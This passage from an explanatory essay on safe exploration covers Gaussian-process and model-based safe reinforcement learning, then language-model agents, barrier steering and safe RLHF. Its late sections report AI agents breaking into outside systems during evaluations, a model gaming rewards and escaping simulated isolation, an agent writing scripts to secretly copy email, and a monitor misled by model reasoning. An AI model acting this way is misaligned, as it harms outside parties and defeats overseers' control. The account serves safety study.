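The term φ(ζ) is the negative natural log of the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of its mean everywhere. If that probability and δ are both 1%, the formula gives the following numbers.

| State variables | Norm bound B | Versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 760 |
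| 2 | 1 | about 125,000 |
| 2 | 3 | about 370 million |
| 4 | 1 | about 3.4 billion |

Even these figures are optimistic. With 100 steps per episode, a maximum cost of 1 per step, two state variables and σ = 0.1, Δ stays below 1 only if ζ is less than 0.000007. A random function would almost never stay that close to its mean, so φ(ζ) would be far larger than in the table.

The experiments used 30 versions with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural ensembles. For 30 versions to satisfy the theorem at δ = 1%, each random version would need about a 14% chance of being close enough to the real system. Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and observe that far fewer samples kept the agent safe in practice. They describe the neural variant as a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems".

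Even the main Gaussian-process experiments did not use the method from the proof, which follows one complete version of the dynamics through an episode. They drew a new random prediction at every step, which is faster. In a separate comparison on two tasks, neither method had any violations, but a third variant slightly exceeded the budget on the cart-pole.

SBSRL explores by requiring each policy to pass through at least a set total of uncertainty, rather than by adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the agent uses it. Once no safe policy can reach the total, exploration ends and the agent keeps the best safe policy. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy is safe and the final one is within ε of the best that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The bound on the number of episodes grows with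 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the bound by four or slightly more.

On a simulated pendulum and cart-pole, SBSRL stayed within its budget over five seeds, while a version that applied the budget only to the average prediction exceeded it. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration.

The neural version ran 25 times on each of five larger simulated tasks. It stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. The two algorithms share much of their architecture, which makes the comparison fair in its details, but it is not independent because the two teams overlap.

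Vignola and colleagues then repeated the race-car test with three seeds and 75 episodes. They first trained the networks on 25,000 transitions from a safe but slow policy. To compensate for the delays, they gave the networks the last five states and actions, 45 numbers in all. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and kept the cost within the budget, which again allowed light contact with the tyres. Using the ensemble's average prediction instead led to higher costs. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often a method like this fails.

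### If the simulator is good

Yang and colleagues accept that safe exploration is unnecessary if the simulator is accurate enough, or the recorded data extensive enough, for the agent to learn a policy that engineers can install and never change. Engineers can also test a fixed policy for as long as they like before release, and the results still apply afterwards because the policy does not change. Nobody has to return the machine to its starting position after every episode, as both race-car experiments required.

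This approach does not need a perfect simulator. SPiDR, another algorithm that As and colleagues published in 2025, trains a policy in many versions of a simulator that differ in, for example, friction or motor strength. It adds a penalty to the cost wherever the versions disagree about the next state. If one version predicts that the car will stop before the tyre and another predicts a collision, the policy learns to approach more slowly. The aim is a policy that is safe on the real machine from its first run, with no further learning.

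Such caution reduces performance. Suppose a car is 0.2 metres from a wall, and the engineer knows only that its brakes can slow it by between 0.5 and 1 m/s each second. A fixed policy must be safe even with the weakest brakes, which limits the car's speed to about 0.45 m/s. If measurements show that the brakes can slow the car by at least 0.9 m/s each second, the limit rises to 0.6 m/s. The effect was larger on the real race car, where the simulator-trained policy collected only about half the reward that the car could collect after learning online.

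Yang and colleagues reply that accurate simulators are rare for robots and cars. This also weakens the case for methods like SOOPER, because their safety depends on a starting policy that may have been trained in the same poor simulator. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the starting policies for their simulated tasks. If the real brakes manage only 0.3, outside the range the engineer allowed for, the fixed policy may hit the wall, and so may SOOPER when it falls back on that policy.

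Online learning therefore improves the performance of a policy that must already be safe. Whether the improvement is worth the risk depends on how much performance the cautious policy sacrifices. For a warehouse robot that already moves fast enough, a fixed policy is simpler. If the cautious policy is too slow to be useful, the engineer can collect data with it, retrain offline, and test each new version before installing it, repeating as needed. However, data from a cautious policy contain little information about the faster manoeuvres that would improve it.

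## Safe exploration for language-model agents

A *language model* is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when its developers connect it to tools so that its text can run a program, edit a file or send a request to another computer. They then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software. The agent attempts each task many times, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These attempts are the agent's exploration, and some of them can affect systems outside the training computers.

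### Proposals from 2016 and 2024

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) doubted that designers could keep advanced agents safe by programming a response to each danger. That approach works for a robot helicopter, which can climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but an agent that runs a power grid could fail in far more ways than its designers can list. The paper also warned that exploring with a coherent plan may do more harm than acting at random. This matters for language models because the programs they write often work, whereas random keystrokes seldom produce a working program.

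The paper described six routes to safe exploration:

- optimise a measure that penalises rare disasters;
- learn from expert demonstrations, and stay close to them when exploring further;
- explore in a simulator;
- explore freely where even the worst action does limited harm;
- allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover;
- ask a person before taking a risky action.

The last route is difficult because the agent may act too often or too fast for people to check, and because it needs something safe to do while it waits.

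Language models have an advantage over the pendulum agents because they have learned from a great many books, and so can often predict that an action is harmful without trying it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of somebody who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. However, a language model's predictions don't come with proven error bounds.

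In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose using three components to prove that an AI system is safe: a *world model* that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a *specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not. Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment had all three on a small scale, with a Gaussian process as the world model, a stability requirement as the specification and a grid check as the verifier. The proof can also cover single outputs instead of the whole system, in which case the verifier works like a safety filter.

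Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at 2 and automated searches for failures at 4 or 5. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked.

### An agent that edits files and sends requests

Suppose an agent has to correct the addresses in a company's customer files and send the new list to a delivery firm's web service.

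The methods in earlier sections assume that the agent can measure the state. The program that runs this agent can read every file exactly, but it can't read the delivery firm's database. Depending on a setting in that database, the same request might update a test account or send out 4,000 parcels.

Smooth dynamics have no useful counterpart for language-model agents. Adding one space after the slash in a command that deletes the folder "old/data" can make it delete two folders, "old" and "data". If harm is bounded, a Lipschitz constant exists because two different commands differ by at least one character. But the constant would have to be as large as the worst harm that a one-character change can cause, so a harmless trial could not be used to certify similar commands as safe.

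Documented rules can take the place of smoothness. A designer who knows how the file system works can use a finite model of it to build a shield, such as a shield that blocks all outside requests once the agent has opened a confidential file. This shield has to store only whether the agent has opened such a file, but somebody must have marked the right files as confidential.

A copy of the files on an isolated computer can serve as the known safe set, since the agent can delete everything there without harm. This corresponds to the fourth route in the 2016 list, and it works only if the isolation holds. An agent may look for a way out of the computer if getting out would raise its score, whereas gusts of wind are not directed at the weak points in a quadrotor's safety margin.

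The obvious backup policy is to stop and ask. Stopping is usually safer for software than for a moving car, but if an agent replacing a company's address list has deleted the old list and not yet written the new one, stopping leaves the company with no addresses. Databases avoid this problem by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

A saved copy restores the files exactly, but no one can recall a request once the delivery firm has acted on it. Developers can also reset the agent itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, undid three days of reinforcement learning in February 2026 because the model had begun to game its rewards. Such a reset removes what the model learned but would not reverse anything it had done to an outside system.

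A designer can therefore supply everything except smoothness for the isolated files, and can use rules in place of smoothness. Almost none of this applies to the request. The agent could practise on a simulated delivery service, but inaccurate simulators would again be a problem.

### Barriers and reachable sets for text

Several teams look for smoothness inside the language model instead. At each token the network computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which a program can adjust gradually. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains classifiers to predict from the hidden state whether a response is safe, and uses them as barrier functions that steer the hidden state away from unsafe regions. The paper reports far fewer unsafe responses and far fewer successful attacks on several families of models. Its guarantees are "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property",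 so a harmful response that the classifiers mistake for safe will get through. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies a related tool, a barrier Lyapunov function, whose value grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the permitted set.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) tries to detect harmful text before the model writes it. A classifier gives each hidden state z a score ℓ, and the value at token t is the lowest score in the rest of the response:

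V(z(t)) = min of ℓ(z(τ)) for τ from t to T

If the next three scores are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, the value is already −0.2 while the text is still harmless, so a program can intervene early. This calculation is weaker than the reachability analysis for the quadrotor, which covered every disturbance within its bounds. V describes only the continuation that results if the model always picks its most likely token. It doesn't cover less likely tokens, a user's reply or the output of a tool.

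These methods control what the model writes. When an agent uses tools, the harm depends on what another computer does with that text. For example, a request to a delivery firm has the same wording whether it goes through a test account or a live one.

The transfer is more convincing where engineers have a physical model. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model ranks possible driving decisions, each combining a speed change with a lane choice. Reachability analysis then checks the decisions, and the car carries out one that passes, such as stopping in its lane. Nobody has to prove anything about the language model, because the check covers the car's movement. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to robots. It argues that earlier methods often relied on a known model of the system, and that this model may be wrong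 in practice.

### Learning from human judgements

Developers also train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare responses and training favours the ones they prefer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise helpfulness while keeping the expected harmlessness score above a limit. They require every policy the program runs during training to meet this limit. Their algorithm is a log-barrier method, but it never sees a score, only people's answers to simple questions. Each round has three steps:

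1. Generate responses with the current policy and ask evaluators whether each is harmless enough. The share of positive answers gives an estimate of the safety margin, from which the program subtracts an allowance for error.
2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions. Ask evaluators whether each changed policy's response is more helpful, and more harmless, than the original's.
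3. Update the parameters in the direction that these answers favour, by a step small enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

For language models, the counterpart of smoothness is that the average score changes smoothly with the parameters, because a small parameter change only slightly changes the probability of each response. Changing one character can still make a response harmful, so the guarantee covers only the average and allows individual harmful responses.

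The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy, including the slightly changed ones in step 2, stays within the limits. It assumes a starting policy known to be safe, a known relation between scores and answers, and smooth policies. Near any limit, some change of parameters must also move away from all the nearby limits at once.

Chen and colleagues first tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three limits. Over ten seeds it never broke a limit, while a Lagrangian-type method broke one in about two thirds of its rounds. They then applied the algorithm to a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, freezing its roughly three billion parameters and training only eight added ones. The model answered prompts and used no tools, and they simulated the evaluators from two other neural networks' scores. Over three seeds, every estimated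 margin stayed positive and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The Lagrangian-type method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had negative estimated margins.

The result is far from practical training. With the batch sizes used, 300 rounds take about 157 million simulated answers. One term in the theoretical number of answers grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so going from eight parameters to eight million would multiply that term by 10³⁰.

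The experiments also can't have used the theorem's error allowance. For the artificial problem, the formula gives an allowance of more than 40, while the starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52, so the algorithm would have classified its starting policy as unsafe. The absence of safety violations is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee, as it was for the pendulum and quadrotor teams that set their error bars by hand.

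### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

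OpenAI paused training again in September and expected to need further pauses as AI develops (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to test its isolation and fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, said that no incident had caused the delay (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026).

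In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and gave them access. The models also ran without the safeguards of the released versions. Since a model doesn't learn during a test, these incidents were not unsafe exploration in the strict sense, but they show how a trained policy behaved outside the safe set that people believed it was in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic ran this search itself, and an earlier one had missed the fourth incident. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

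Training still matters, because it produces the policy. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn reward by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its simulated isolation and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Even if every action during training had been harmless, the resulting policy would still have been dangerous, and a filter that judges one action at a time can't detect that danger.

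In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but had never run them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company thinks this may be a similar side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but is uncertain.

Both companies responded with something like a safety filter. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an action before it runs if the model appears to be trying to leave its test environment. OpenAI checks the model's internal activity at every token and alerts staff to possible violations. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a violation within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. Because an agent can send many requests in half an hour, the alert is better at limiting damage than preventing it.

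These filters are learned classifiers without a proven error rate. Anthropic found in tests that its live blocking reliably caught the behaviours. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues believe that formal guarantees can extend to such agents, beginning with narrow properties. Their examples include a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. When people are involved, the world model can list everything they might do instead of predicting what they will do, much like Yang and colleagues' lists of possible next states. This makes the agent more cautious, because no request counts as safe if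 the delivery firm might do anything with it.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. One reply is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Like the per-step guarantees described earlier, this bound shrinks as the task gets longer, and calculating it requires knowing ε. In Anthropic's incidents, the mistake was a single assumption, that there was no internet access, which was false at every step, so a proof that relied on it would not have guaranteed safety.

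Another reply is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an agent only has to foresee the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the agent might choose. The agent's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

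The specification may be the harder part. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They hope that AI systems will help to write and criticise specifications. Developers need that help even for simpler specifications. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from rewards that could be gamed to broken tasks. Each environment covered a limited task with a defined reward, which is far easier to specify than the absence of harm.

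On this evidence, certificates can cover the parts of an agent's environment that follow documented rules, such as file permissions and network connections. Nobody has yet produced a model or specification good enough to support a proof about effects that pass through other people and organisations. In the example, a verifier could show that the agent can send its list only to the delivery firm, but not that the addresses are right or that the firm will do nothing harmful with them.
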